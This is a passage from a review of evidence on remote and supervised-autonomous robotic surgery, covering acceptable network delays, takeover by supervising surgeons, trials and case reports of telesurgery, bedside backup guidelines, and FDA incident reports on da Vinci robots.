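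Papers on telesurgery commonly quote a delay limit of 150 or 200 ms. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* puts the ideal range at 0 to 200 ms and reports that surgeons perform worse above 300 ms. The Brazilian programme in *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* would hand control to the local surgeon if the delay reached 200 ms, but it never came close. Delays recorded during operations on patients have ranged from about 20–48 ms between Chinese cities to an average of 164 ms between Asia and the Middle East.

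The evidence for the 200 ms figure is thin. Part of it comes from an experiment in which 16 medical students used a simulator with delays of up to 1,000 ms and rated their own performance. According to *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications*, the experimenters concluded that delays below 200 ms were ideal, 300 ms was also suitable, and 400 to 500 ms might be acceptable.

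Other laboratories had accepted delays of 250, 300 or even 500 ms, but with stationary targets. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) put the target on a platform that moved from side to side 12 times a minute, roughly as breathing would. Thirty-four people, from medical students to surgeons who operate with robots, moved rings, sticks and rope with a teleoperated robot. The median time for the hardest task, which needed both hands, rose from 40.7 seconds with no delay to 51.2 seconds at 100 ms and 58.7 seconds at 150 ms. Dropped objects and other faults rose steeply between 200 and 300 ms.

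Participants became slower as the delay increased, even though they all experienced the delays in increasing order and practice should have made their later attempts faster. This strengthens the result, although tiredness may have contributed. Nankaku and colleagues proposed a limit of 100 ms and thought that clipping and cutting blood vessels would be difficult at 150 ms or more, but nobody in the experiment clipped a vessel, and only five participants had experience of robotic surgery.

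The platform's movement also matters for remote approval. If its whole travel was 1 cm, it moved at an average of 4 mm per second, or about 1.5 mm in 378 ms. A supervisor approving a clip on a breathing patient sees where the duct was a moment earlier, so the robot itself has to keep tracking the duct.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) separated the effects of delay from those of interruption. Fifteen engineering students used a surgical console to move pegs in a simulator.

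| Average delay | Time per peg | Collisions | Repeated attempts | Pegs moved successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 ms | 22.1 s | 0 to 3 per round | 4 to 9 per round | 266 of 267, over three rounds |
| 100 ms | 27.1 s | 6 | 6 | 86 of 90 |
| 300 ms | 34.1 s | 14 | 13 | 83 of 90 |
| 500 ms | 47.9 s | 26 | 37 | 83 of 90 |

Unpredictable interruptions of up to a second blocked about 30% of commands and slowed the students as much as the 500 ms delay did. An interruption is worse for someone supervising an autonomous robot, because a command to stop cannot get through. The longest interruptions in the experiment lasted up to three seconds, long enough for a tool moving at 5 mm per second to travel 15 mm. The robot therefore has to stop by itself when it loses the link.

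Limits from different experiments are also hard to compare because "delay" doesn't always refer to the same part of the loop. Zhang and colleagues delayed only the commands, while the picture arrived normally. The medical students' delay ran from the hand movement until its result appeared on the monitor. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* reports a network delay of 4 ms but a camera-to-screen time of 92 ms in a test between hospitals 150 km apart. A hospital that checked only its network delay against a 200 ms limit would miss most of the delay its surgeons experienced.

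### The Chicago experiments

The University of Illinois Chicago and the Uniformed Services University in Bethesda, Maryland, tested remote robotic surgery with longer delays on human cadavers. The US Navy paid for the work because it wants surgeons on land to treat casualties aboard ships over satellite links. Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues (2026) presented the results in April as *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, and Merchant, Bianco and colleagues published them under the same title in *Annals of Surgery*.

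Four surgeons teleoperated a modified Mira robot over a fibre-optic link between the two universities, 1,096 km apart. They performed 12 gallbladder removals and 14 dissections of the right colon, without rejoining the bowel. The robot contributed 50 ms of delay and the network 28 ms. The researchers added up to 300 ms more, for a total of 78 to 378 ms. They recorded the operating time, a senior surgeon's rating of each performance, and the operating surgeon's rating of the workload.

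The performance ratings stayed between 4 and 5 out of 5. Delay had no clear relation to these ratings (p = 0.41), the workload scores (p = 0.47) or the time for gallbladder removal (p = 0.47), but the colon dissections became faster as the delay increased (p = 0.005).

A longer delay is very unlikely to make a surgeon faster, so something else probably changed along with the delay. Practice could explain the result if the longer delays tended to come later, and practice could also have hidden a real slowing in the gallbladder operations. The experiments covered only 26 operations by four surgeons, and the ratings were crowded near the top of the scale, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

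One cadaver had a bile duct injury, which Bartlett and colleagues attribute to poor preservation rather than an error in dissection. The researchers acknowledge that cadavers don't bleed, so the experiments didn't test bleeding, the emergency in which a delay of a third of a second might matter most. The link was also nearly perfect, with no lost data and almost no variation in delay. Several of the researchers work for Sovato, which supplied the link, or for Virtual Incision, which makes the robot.

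Stephen Bartlett, who led the project, told UIC's news service that the 150 ms limit was "just conjecture". He is right that no experiment has found a sharp boundary there. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, a letter published a month before the Chicago results. They called 200 to 320 ms manageable only under the best conditions. The Chicago work does show that experienced surgeons can complete these dissections over a steady link with a delay of 378 ms. But they were moving the instruments themselves and could adapt to the delay, so their success is weak evidence that a supervisor could stop an autonomous arm in time.

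### Situation awareness

After taking over and stopping the arm, the supervisor may have to finish the step. This requires situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. In a gallbladder operation, these would be seeing blood beside the duct, realising that it comes from a torn artery, and expecting it to cover the duct within seconds.

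A surgeon who has done the dissection knows which tissue was stuck and why the last clip sits where it does, but someone who only watched may have seen all this without working out what it meant, because they didn't have to act on it. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* warns that surgeons may become less aware while the robot works alone, and so handle the takeover less well. It also notes that studies of surgical automation rarely test hand-over.

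The closest experiment used a surgical console to drive a simulated car. For *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025), Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues fitted a steering wheel to the hand controllers of a da Vinci console and showed the road in its viewer. The experiment had four different drives and fifteen volunteers, mostly young adults, all with driving licences. While the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, the volunteers kept their heads out of the viewer and typed a text message. Then an alarm sounded and they were given control, with the car three seconds from a pedestrian who either stepped into the road or stayed safely on the pavement.

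After each drive, the volunteers answered questions about what had been around them. They gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and scored nothing for "I don't know". Takács (2020) had used the same scoring system in a pilot with seven people, described in *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*.

| | Drives without a collision | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|---|
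| Average time to first use of the controls | 2.70 s | 2.82 s |
| Average awareness score | 3.873 | 2.785 |

Drivers who crashed had reacted almost as fast as the others but seemed less aware of their surroundings, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation matters more than touching the controls quickly. This is plausible, but awareness was significantly related to collisions only in the last two drives, and drivers answered the questions about awareness afterwards, so a crash could have affected what they remembered.

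Collisions, mostly with the kerb, happened most often in the second drive, when the pedestrian was in no danger but a car was approaching. A false alarm can therefore cause harm by making an unprepared person take control.

If the human time in the earlier calculation is 2.7 seconds instead of one second, the distance rises to 14.3 mm with a delay of 50 ms and 15.9 mm with a delay of 378 ms. The 2.7 seconds covers only the time until the person first used the controls, and that first action may not have been correct.

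### What driving studies can teach surgeons

Researchers have studied takeovers in cars far longer than in surgery. Levendovics and colleagues cite takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers in non-urgent situations. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the experiment, and when the alert included a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing another visual task. Studies with longer average times also had a wider spread, so a system with a slow average probably has some very slow users, and an operating room has to allow for them.

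People who take back control quickly may still not be paying full attention. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes tests with 97 people in British driving simulators. The car drove itself for two to four minutes before signalling the person to take over. The rules for one approved type of self-driving system allow 10 seconds for this, and some participants needed longer. People using a mobile phone often took control quickly but kept using the phone. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors before driving on.

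The drivers' times shouldn't be applied directly to surgery. Many of the drivers were reading, playing a game or typing, whereas a surgeon supervising a robot is supposed to be watching and might respond sooner. But steering and braking are everyday skills, while a surgeon has to guide several instruments through a narrow view of tissue that may have changed shape. Stopping a car often ends the immediate danger, but stopping a robot halfway through cutting an artery leaves the patient bleeding.

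Remote controls also take time to engage. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes an industrial robot whose operator could finish a failed task using a force-feedback controller. In 20 trials, the operator took 3 to 10 seconds to go from a stopped robot to effective manual control, and completed the task in 19. In the other trial, the robot collided with itself without the operator noticing, even though the screen showed its whole posture.

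### Robots that ask for help

Surgeons have had more practice taking over from one another than from robots. In *The Feasibility of Telerobotic Pancreaticojejunostomy Using a Surgical Robot*, remote and local surgeons swapped control without problems. In *Ensuring communication redundancy and establishing a telementoring system for robotic telesurgery*, remote instructors intervened while local surgeons removed gallbladders, which did not measurably lengthen the operation. But a surgeon who hands over can explain what has gone wrong, whereas a robot that has mistaken the artery for the duct will still mislabel it when handing over.

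The closest test with an autonomous surgical robot is *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), by Thompson, Koe and colleagues. A da Vinci research robot had to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a chosen shape. Five neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, each proposed a movement, and the robot followed their average. The researchers used disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. Disagreement usually fell more sharply at the first step in runs that succeeded. This change separated good runs from bad ones well, although the amount of disagreement did not. If disagreement fell too little, the robot asked for help and a human finished the task by teleoperation.

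Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of 40 trials, because the researchers deliberately included poor grasps and unfamiliar shapes. When the robot judged its uncertainty by the position of its gripper, it requested help in 19 of those 21 trials and unnecessarily in four of the other 19. This reduced the failure rate from 52.5% to 5%. Under a stricter rule that also considered the gripper's rotation, the robot missed only one failure but made nine unnecessary requests.

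These takeovers were unusually easy because the robot asked for help at the start of the task, before much could go wrong, and the worst outcome was a misshapen piece of meat. Thompson and colleagues did not report how long the human took to gain control or understand the situation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can sometimes ask for help early, but it provides little evidence about how well a surgeon could take over during a bleed.

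### When the human should step in

A supervisor who watches continuously may catch errors that the robot cannot recognise, but must pay constant attention and, as Thompson and colleagues point out, guess accurately what the robot will do next. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and found that novices and experts timed their interventions differently. A safety case for surgery would need reaction times from the surgeons who will do the supervising, including the slowest.

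Fixed approval points let surgeons make the most important decisions without time pressure. In the gallbladder procedure, the robot could pause for approval before each of the six clips and two cuts. At 10 seconds each, these eight pauses would add 80 seconds to the operation. Surgeons could still make bad decisions, since they accepted most of the wrong cutting lines even on still pictures. The pauses also would not prevent an instrument from slipping after approval or tearing something on the way to the next clip.

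Having the robot request help demands the least attention and could let one surgeon supervise several robots. However, a supervisor who does other work between requests is much like the driver typing a message, and has to rebuild awareness each time. Thompson and colleagues suggest weighting each unnecessary request by the chance that the distraction causes a failure elsewhere. Relying on the robot to request help also fails completely when the robot is confident and wrong.

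The best level of human involvement depends on the task. *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found in two experiments on surgical tasks that a simple straight cut went best with minimal supervision, while harder tasks went better but took longer when the human was more involved. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) argues that when control returns to the surgeon should depend on the robot's uncertainty as well as the stage of the task.

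The methods can work together because they fail in different situations. A robot could wait for approval before every clip and cut, stop and ask for help when it is uncertain or loses the link, and work the rest of the time while a remote surgeon watches continuously. When it asks for help, it should hold still long enough for the remote surgeon to look around before taking the controls. If an artery is already bleeding, there is no time for that, and a surgeon at the bedside may have to act before the remote surgeon understands what happened.

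## Trials and case reports of remote operations on patients

Surgeons have operated on patients in other cities and on other continents, usually with a second surgeon standing by near the patient. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 500 remote robotic operations worldwide. A human controlled the robot in all the operations described here, so they test the communications link and the backup team, but not whether anyone can supervise an AI. They are still relevant to supervised autonomy because remote supervision would need the same bedside backup.

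### A randomised trial in five Chinese hospitals

The strongest evidence comes from the first randomised trial of telesurgery, published in *The BMJ* in January 2026 as *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*. Five Chinese hospitals enrolled 72 people who needed their prostate or a kidney tumour removed. The researchers randomly assigned half to telesurgery and half to robotic surgery with the surgeon on site. Surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in Hefei, Harbin, Hangzhou and Urumqi, 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and surgeons in those four cities operated on patients in Beijing.

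Dedicated lines with a backup carried the video and commands. A second console was in the patient's operating room, so a local surgeon could take control of the same robot arms if the remote system failed.

An operation counted as a success if the team followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ, did not change the surgical method, and did not have to postpone because of a system fault. Passing control to the local surgeon counted as a failure, even if the patient was unharmed.

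The researchers tested whether telesurgery was non-inferior to local surgery, which they defined in advance as no more than 10 percentage points worse. They had no earlier trial to guide their choice of margin, so they looked at success rates for the da Vinci robot, which had ranged from 79.2% to 96.5% at different stages of its development. They also reasoned that a failed remote operation would usually become a local robotic one, without opening the patient up.

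Under this generous margin, telesurgery could have failed in almost 10 more operations per 100 and still have passed. That might be tolerable if every extra failure were a smooth takeover, but not if some were torn arteries. Under the definition of success, both count equally as failures.

Nine patients withdrew before surgery, four from the telesurgery group and five from the other.

| | Telesurgery | Local surgery |
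|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 36 | 36 |
| Patients remaining after withdrawals | 32 | 31 |
| Successes among those remaining | 32 (100%) | 30 (96.8%) |
| Successes with estimates for those who withdrew | 36 (100%) | 34 (94.4%) |
| Median operating time | 151.5 min | 135.0 min |
| Median blood loss | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| Tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 3% | 16% |
| Surgeon's median workload score | 29 | 48 |

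After adjusting for differences between surgeons, the researchers estimated that telesurgery's success rate was 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% credible interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. The lower end is well within the 10-point margin, so telesurgery met the criterion for noninferiority.

The only observed failure was in the local group. A piece of equipment crushed one of the robot's cables before the patient was anaesthetised, and the operation was delayed three days for a repair. No local surgeon took over a remote operation, so the trial provides no evidence about takeover. It is good evidence that telesurgery works over well-run dedicated lines, but with only 32 remote operations, all without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

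The trial's average network delays of 20 to 48 ms do not include the time needed to process and display the video. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier trial with the same model of robot, gives about 40 ms for those steps, in addition to 17 to 53 ms for the network. Surgeons in that trial performed the whole operation remotely for all 18 patients, over distances of 450 to 2,200 km, but there was no comparison group.

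Surgeons in the randomised trial rated remote operations as less work, though it is hard to see why operating from another city should be easier. The researchers suspect that knowing which kind of operation they had done influenced the surgeons' ratings. The published table also seems to contain a mistake, because the adjusted difference of −6.26 points lies outside its confidence interval of −31.52 to −6.41. The figure matches the size of the standard error, and the middle of the interval, about −19, agrees with the gap between the two medians. The trial's main result comes from a separate analysis and does not depend on these figures.

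The surgical teams also judged whether their own operations had succeeded. They used criteria fixed in advance, and others can check their judgments against the video recordings, but an independent panel's judgments would have been more convincing.

### How far the trial's result applies

The choice of surgeons and patients favoured telesurgery. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, and the trial excluded people with severe heart disease or a body mass index above 30. Of the 381 people screened, 309 did not take part. The researchers attribute the withdrawals to a lack of confidence in Chinese-made robots and in telesurgery. Most of those who withdrew chose a da Vinci operation instead.

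Naeem Soomro, a professor of urology and council member of the Royal College of Surgeons of England, said in The Independent's *How robots are allowing surgeons to safely perform common operations* that the risks to patients were not yet fully understood and that the trial's findings did not show telesurgery to be as safe and effective as standard robotic surgery in routine practice. He added that the researchers had not studied long-term results, cost or training, a limitation they acknowledge. BMJ Group's *Telesurgery as reliable as standard robotic surgery for some urological procedures* describes an accompanying editorial that called for standard ways of evaluating telesurgery.

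Soomro's caution is justified, though the trial was too small to settle those questions. The trial also compared remote experts with experts on site, but for patients whose hospital has no specialist, the alternatives to telesurgery are a less experienced surgeon or a long journey. The hospitals in the trial could also provide a surgeon able to take over. The trial therefore did not measure how much a patient in a small hospital would gain, or how well a small hospital would cope if the remote surgeon could no longer control the robot.

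### The loose cable in São Paulo

A remote surgeon lost control of the robot during an operation in Brazil. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five consecutive operations between 24 February and 3 March 2026. The surgeon sat at the University of São Paulo's medical school, and the patients were about 5 km away in its university hospital. The university's existing wired network connected the two sites, with a delay of about 12 ms.

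The first patient was a 59-year-old man having his prostate removed. Near the end of the operation, a cable came loose at the hospital and cut the connection between the console and the robot. The bedside surgeon took control and finished the remaining 10 minutes or so without difficulty. The patient went home the next day and had no complications in the following 30 days.

The long-distance network kept working throughout, so neither a second network line nor network-only monitoring would have prevented the failure. A cable in the patient's hospital also caused the one failure in the Chinese trial. Two events are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a safety case needs to cover the cables and connectors beside the patient as thoroughly as the link between cities.

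The handover in São Paulo was a fairly easy test, because the operation was nearly over and Artifon and colleagues report no bleeding or other emergency at the time. A cable coming loose halfway through cutting a large artery would have been much more dangerous. They do not give the time between the loss of control and the bedside surgeon's first movement, which a safety case would need most.

Two other operations in the series had problems that did not lead to a takeover. During a hysterectomy, the hospital briefly lost power, but a battery supply kept the robot and network running. In the other operation, to remove a fatty tumour from behind the throat, the hospital lacked adequate equipment for head and neck surgery, so the bedside surgeon would say only that the patient's safety "depends". The remote surgeon completed that operation, but a bedside surgeon without the right instruments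 may be unable to finish one that goes wrong.

The chest surgery programme described in *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* had rules for takeover if the delay exceeded 200 ms, a technical or surgical problem arose, or the local console developed any fault. Neither of its two operations met any of these conditions, and the surgeons acknowledge that the rules are therefore untested under real network problems.

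Those two patients also appear to be among the five in the other Brazilian series. Both papers report the same hospitals and ethics approval, and both describe a 21-year-old man whose chest operation took 106 minutes. The two papers should not be counted as independent evidence.

They also give different rules for what seem to be the same operations. Artifon and colleagues had no fixed limit for the delay and relied on the remote surgeon to judge whether it was safe to continue. A fixed limit is easier to rehearse and to check afterwards, but a surgeon using judgement can take account of what they are doing at that moment. A team that uses both needs to know which takes priority.

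### From Shanghai to Kuwait

The longest delays in these operations occurred between Shanghai and Kuwait City, 6,935 km apart. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes how a surgeon at the robot manufacturer's headquarters in Shanghai removed the prostates of three patients in Kuwait City and operated on the kidney tumours of two others. The delay averaged 181 ms in the first operation, with a few peaks above 300 ms that lasted a second or two. In the other four, it averaged about 164 ms and never exceeded 216 ms. The researchers credit part of the improvement to a relay server in Shanghai, and they scheduled the operations for when the network was less busy.

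None of the five patients had complications, and the local surgeon never had to take over. The remote surgeon did not notice the peaks in delay, which suggests that an experienced surgeon can tolerate this much delay during planned operations on selected patients. Blood loss never exceeded 120 ml, so the series does not show whether the same surgeon could have controlled heavy bleeding over that link.

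The Kuwaiti team had a detailed list of reasons for taking over:

- the patient became unstable or had a complication during the operation;
- the delay stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes;
- the network failed and the remote surgeon lost video or sound;
- someone suspected a cyberattack;
- the robot developed a technical fault.

If the robot itself failed, the local surgeon could switch to a da Vinci in the same hospital, ordinary keyhole instruments or open surgery. Few small hospitals would have that many alternatives. The five-minute allowance also looks long, since a surgeon could complete a delicate part of an operation in that time. The local surgeon would have had to rely on the other rules or common sense to step in sooner.

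During two of the prostate operations, the remote surgeon handed control to a trainee in Kuwait and guided the trainee through removing lymph nodes, for 25 minutes in one patient and 30 in the other. This is the closest any of these reports comes to remote supervision, although the surgeon was supervising a person rather than a robot. Control passed between Shanghai and Kuwait several times, taking less than five seconds each time. These exchanges were planned, and both people had been following the operation, so they do not show how long an unexpected takeover would take.

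### How often the backup was needed

| Series | Remote operations | Distance | Average delay | Takeovers after a technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, randomised trial | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms (network only) | 0 |
| China, earlier trial | 18 | 450–2,200 km | 17–53 ms (network only) | 0 |
| Shanghai to Kuwait City | 5 | 6,935 km | 160–181 ms | 0 |
| São Paulo | 5 | About 5 km | About 12 ms | 1 |

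One takeover in 60 operations is a rate of 1.7%, but with so few operations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. Even that range is rough, because the robots, networks and patients differed.

Published reports probably make telesurgery look more reliable than it is. Fong and colleagues say surgeons have performed more than 500 remote operations, but the studies they list add up to fewer than 200. Their table also counts all 72 patients in the randomised trial, although only 32 had telesurgery. Most of the listed studies report no conversions, and surgeons are more likely to write up an operation that went well. The two conversions in the table are from a 2003 report of operations between Baltimore and Rome, where the problems listed were a severely disturbed heart rhythm and scar tissue around a kidney. A backup team therefore has to be ready for problems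 with the patient as well as the equipment.

### Operations in Gibraltar and Florida

Recent operations have brought telesurgery to Britain and to hospitals within the United States, but each adds very little to the evidence on safety. The London Clinic (2026) announced that Prokar Dasgupta, working from a console in London on 4 March, had removed the prostate of a patient 2,400 km away at St Bernard's Hospital in Gibraltar, with a delay of 48 ms. A trial operation on 11 February had spared another patient a planned journey to London.

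The two hospitals' announcements show that the link worked. The news site Libnanews rightly points out that they do not describe the backup plan in case it failed.

The prostate operation in Florida, in which a second surgeon stood beside the patient, took place on 25 October 2026. Vipul Patel controlled the robot from another hospital 35 miles away. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away*, hospital officials call it the first reported robotic telesurgery between two hospitals in the United States. The same research programme had already carried out 10 operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola, the first on 14 June 2025, according to AdventHealth, the hospital group that runs the programme.

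The Florida team worked under an investigational device exemption from the FDA, which allows researchers to study a device on patients before the agency has cleared it for general use. The exemption does not mean that the FDA has found the system safe and effective. Mint's *Cancer surgery from 35 miles away* reports that the patient was recovering well and that Patel said important questions about safety and effectiveness were still under investigation. One successful operation cannot answer those questions, though the full study may help to.

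### How the bedside backup should work

Two professional documents from 2026 set out what a hospital should arrange before it relies on a remote surgeon. The recommendations by Fong and colleagues came from a conference that the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association held in November 2025. *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition*, by Mori, Hirano and colleagues (2026), contains the Japan Surgical Society's guidelines. Both documents concern robots that a human controls.

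Fong and colleagues want everyone at both sites to train in simulation before the first patient and periodically afterwards. The training should cover detaching the robot in an emergency, converting to open surgery because of bleeding, failure of the robot or the link, and working together in a crisis. The Japanese guidelines require a written emergency manual, shared in advance, with criteria for suspending the remote operation and for switching to keyhole or open surgery.

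A hospital should classify the risk of an operation when scheduling it. Fong and colleagues call an operation high-risk if the chance of major bleeding that needs a transfusion is above 1.5%, and they also consider the patient's health and the reliability of the technology. Gallbladder removal is close to that threshold. In a large set of urgent cases they cite, 2.0% of patients needed a transfusion, although the rate would probably be lower for planned operations on healthier patients.

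The classification determines where the backup surgeon has to be. For a high-risk operation, a qualified surgeon should be in the operating room during the critical parts. For other operations, the surgeon only has to be on site and available throughout. This is the weakest point in the recommendations, because a cable can come loose in a low-risk operation too. Prostate removal has a transfusion rate of about 1.3%, which is below the bleeding threshold, so the surgeon who rescued the São Paulo operation could have been elsewhere in the building under this rule.

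The two documents also differ on what the backup surgeon must be able to do. Fong and colleagues accept someone who can either perform the procedure or control bleeding. A surgeon who can only control bleeding may save the patient's life but leave the operation unfinished. The Japanese guidelines require the local team to be able to complete the operation without the remote surgeon, but a local surgeon with the necessary certificates may qualify after performing the planned procedure, or receiving direct instruction in it, only once. Japan does not currently permit telesurgery without a surgeon at the patient's hospital.

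On the day of the operation, both teams hold a briefing in addition to the usual one. They confirm that the robot and link work at both ends, test how they will communicate in an emergency, agree on the risk of bleeding, and name the person who will decide in each type of emergency. The patient's hospital needs instruments to do the operation by keyhole or open surgery, along with clamps and sutures for damaged blood vessels. For high-risk operations, it should also have matched blood ready. The Brazilian hospital that lacked equipment for head and neck surgery would not have met these requirements for its throat patient.

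An anaesthetist and nurses are with the patient throughout. The Japanese guidelines also call for engineers who know the robot at both sites, and a separate line for voice and video so that the two teams can still talk if the robot's connection fails. The remote surgeon should be able to see the operating room and the patient's monitors. Fong and colleagues advise that before any high-risk step, such as cutting a major blood vessel, the surgeon consider whether the network is performing well enough to proceed.

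Under the Japanese guidelines, the local surgeon or local staff take the initiative to suspend or end the remote operation if something goes wrong. This seems safer than relying on the remote surgeon's judgement, as the São Paulo team did, because the remote surgeon may have lost the video or may not know how the patient is doing. The local surgeon then takes over from the second console if the robot still works, or removes the robot and continues by another method. The guidelines also require the console to record every change of control, so investigators could measure the handover time, which the São Paulo report doesn't give.

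The Japanese guidelines allow a delay of at most 100 ms for the network and video processing together, so the Kuwait operations would not have met this limit. Fong and colleagues allow up to 300 ms for the whole system and prefer less than 200 ms.

Fong and colleagues strongly recommend their rule on the backup surgeon, and 92% of the experts voted for it, but they rated the evidence for it as low. Two of their 21 recommendations, including one on how the team should share liability, got 76% and 78% of the expert vote, below the conference's 80% threshold. An outside jury of 10 people later approved all 21. Several of the authors work for companies that sell surgical robots or remote links. These companies have an interest in hospitals adopting telesurgery, but requiring a backup surgeon makes it more expensive, so commercial bias is unlikely to explain that rule.

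A hospital that used an autonomous robot would also need a rule for when the link fails and the robot stops itself. The bedside surgeon would have to know in advance whether to let the robot finish the step or take over by hand.

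## Incident reports from surgical robots and AI tools

Regulators' incident databases draw on millions of operations in ordinary hospitals, so they can reveal failures too rare to appear in telesurgery trials. But their information is far less reliable than the trials' data. The reports described here concern teleoperated robots, AI tools that only advise, and systems that guide or limit a surgeon's cuts in bone. None concerns a learned policy performing surgery by itself.

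### How an incident reaches the regulator

In the United States, reports about medical devices go into the FDA's public Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. It receives several hundred thousand reports a year, according to the FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*.

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets different duties for manufacturers and hospitals. A manufacturer has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer only, or to the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, but they can do so voluntarily, as can doctors and patients.

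An American hospital would not have to report to anyone a cable failure like the one in São Paulo, which left the patient unharmed. The manufacturer might have to report it, but only if it learned of the failure.

A report gives the device, the date, the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), codes for the fault and the harm, and a written description. The manufacturer can add its own findings. One field records who was operating the device, but none records what the machine proposed or whether a human approved it.

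The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate how often something goes wrong or to compare devices. If one robot has 200 reports and another has 20, the first may be more dangerous, or hospitals may use it ten times as often, or its manufacturer may report more diligently. A report also doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. Often nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device.

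The FDA is moving these reports to a new system that publishes them in real time, though it will still miss incidents that nobody reports. The agency announced in March 2026 that it would replace the old database, MAUDE, in May, but *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using MAUDE in August.

### Da Vinci reports from 2000 to 2025

The best-known analysis, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), is now mainly of historical interest. It used software to sort 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, when the teleoperated da Vinci dominated robotic surgery. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports.

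The table shows the main types of failure and how often the team restarted the robot, switched to ordinary keyhole or open surgery, or postponed the operation. Some reports belong to more than one category, and nearly half of all reports described other faults, such as damaged cables.

| Failure | Reports | Restarted | Converted | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
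| Electrical sparks or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Instrument moved without a command or did not work | 1,078 | 2.9% | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| System error | 536 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 24.8% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 19.3% | 52.7% | 34.2% |
| All reports | 10,624 | 3.1% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

System errors and video problems matter most for remote supervision, because the robot stops or the supervisor can no longer see. They made up only 7.4% of the reports but 59% of the conversions, in which the team abandoned the robot for another method that somebody at the bedside had to be able to perform. More than half of the reports in each category involved a conversion. The true share of these failures that led to conversion is probably lower, since teams had less reason to report problems they fixed with a quick restart.

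The 1,078 reports of malfunctioning instruments include 52 injuries and two deaths. Not all of these reports involve robots moving by themselves, because the category also includes instruments that the robot failed to recognise or that would not open.

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, counted 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, six times as many as Alemzadeh and colleagues. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls the older data set the most comprehensive. The older rates below are calculated from the totals that Alemzadeh and colleagues published.

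| | Alemzadeh and colleagues | Hsieh and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2013 | January 2015–June 2025 |
| Estimated procedures | 1.75 million | 15.9 million |
| Reports per 100,000 procedures | about 609 | 420.1 |
| Injuries per 100,000 | about 80 | 55.2 |
| Deaths per 100,000 | about 8 | 3.1 |
| Conversions per 100,000 | about 45 | 21.8 |
| Postponed or abandoned per 100,000 | about 15 | 2.1 |

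Every rate fell, but this is weak evidence that the robot became safer. Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by the number of operations in the United States, whereas the 15.9 million looks like a worldwide figure, which would lower the rates even if nothing else changed. UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) gives 1,835,192 operations worldwide with the two main da Vinci models in 2022 alone. Since 2018 the FDA has also let some manufacturers combine malfunctions into quarterly summaries, which could reduce the number of reports.

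Hsieh and Huang also found that the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, had 29.9 times the rate of reported injuries of the X and Xi models, but only 6.2 times the rate of deaths. The SP may well be riskier, or surgeons may use it for more difficult operations. But deaths are harder to overlook than injuries, so the gap between the ratios suggests that some of the difference in injury rates comes from how people report injuries.

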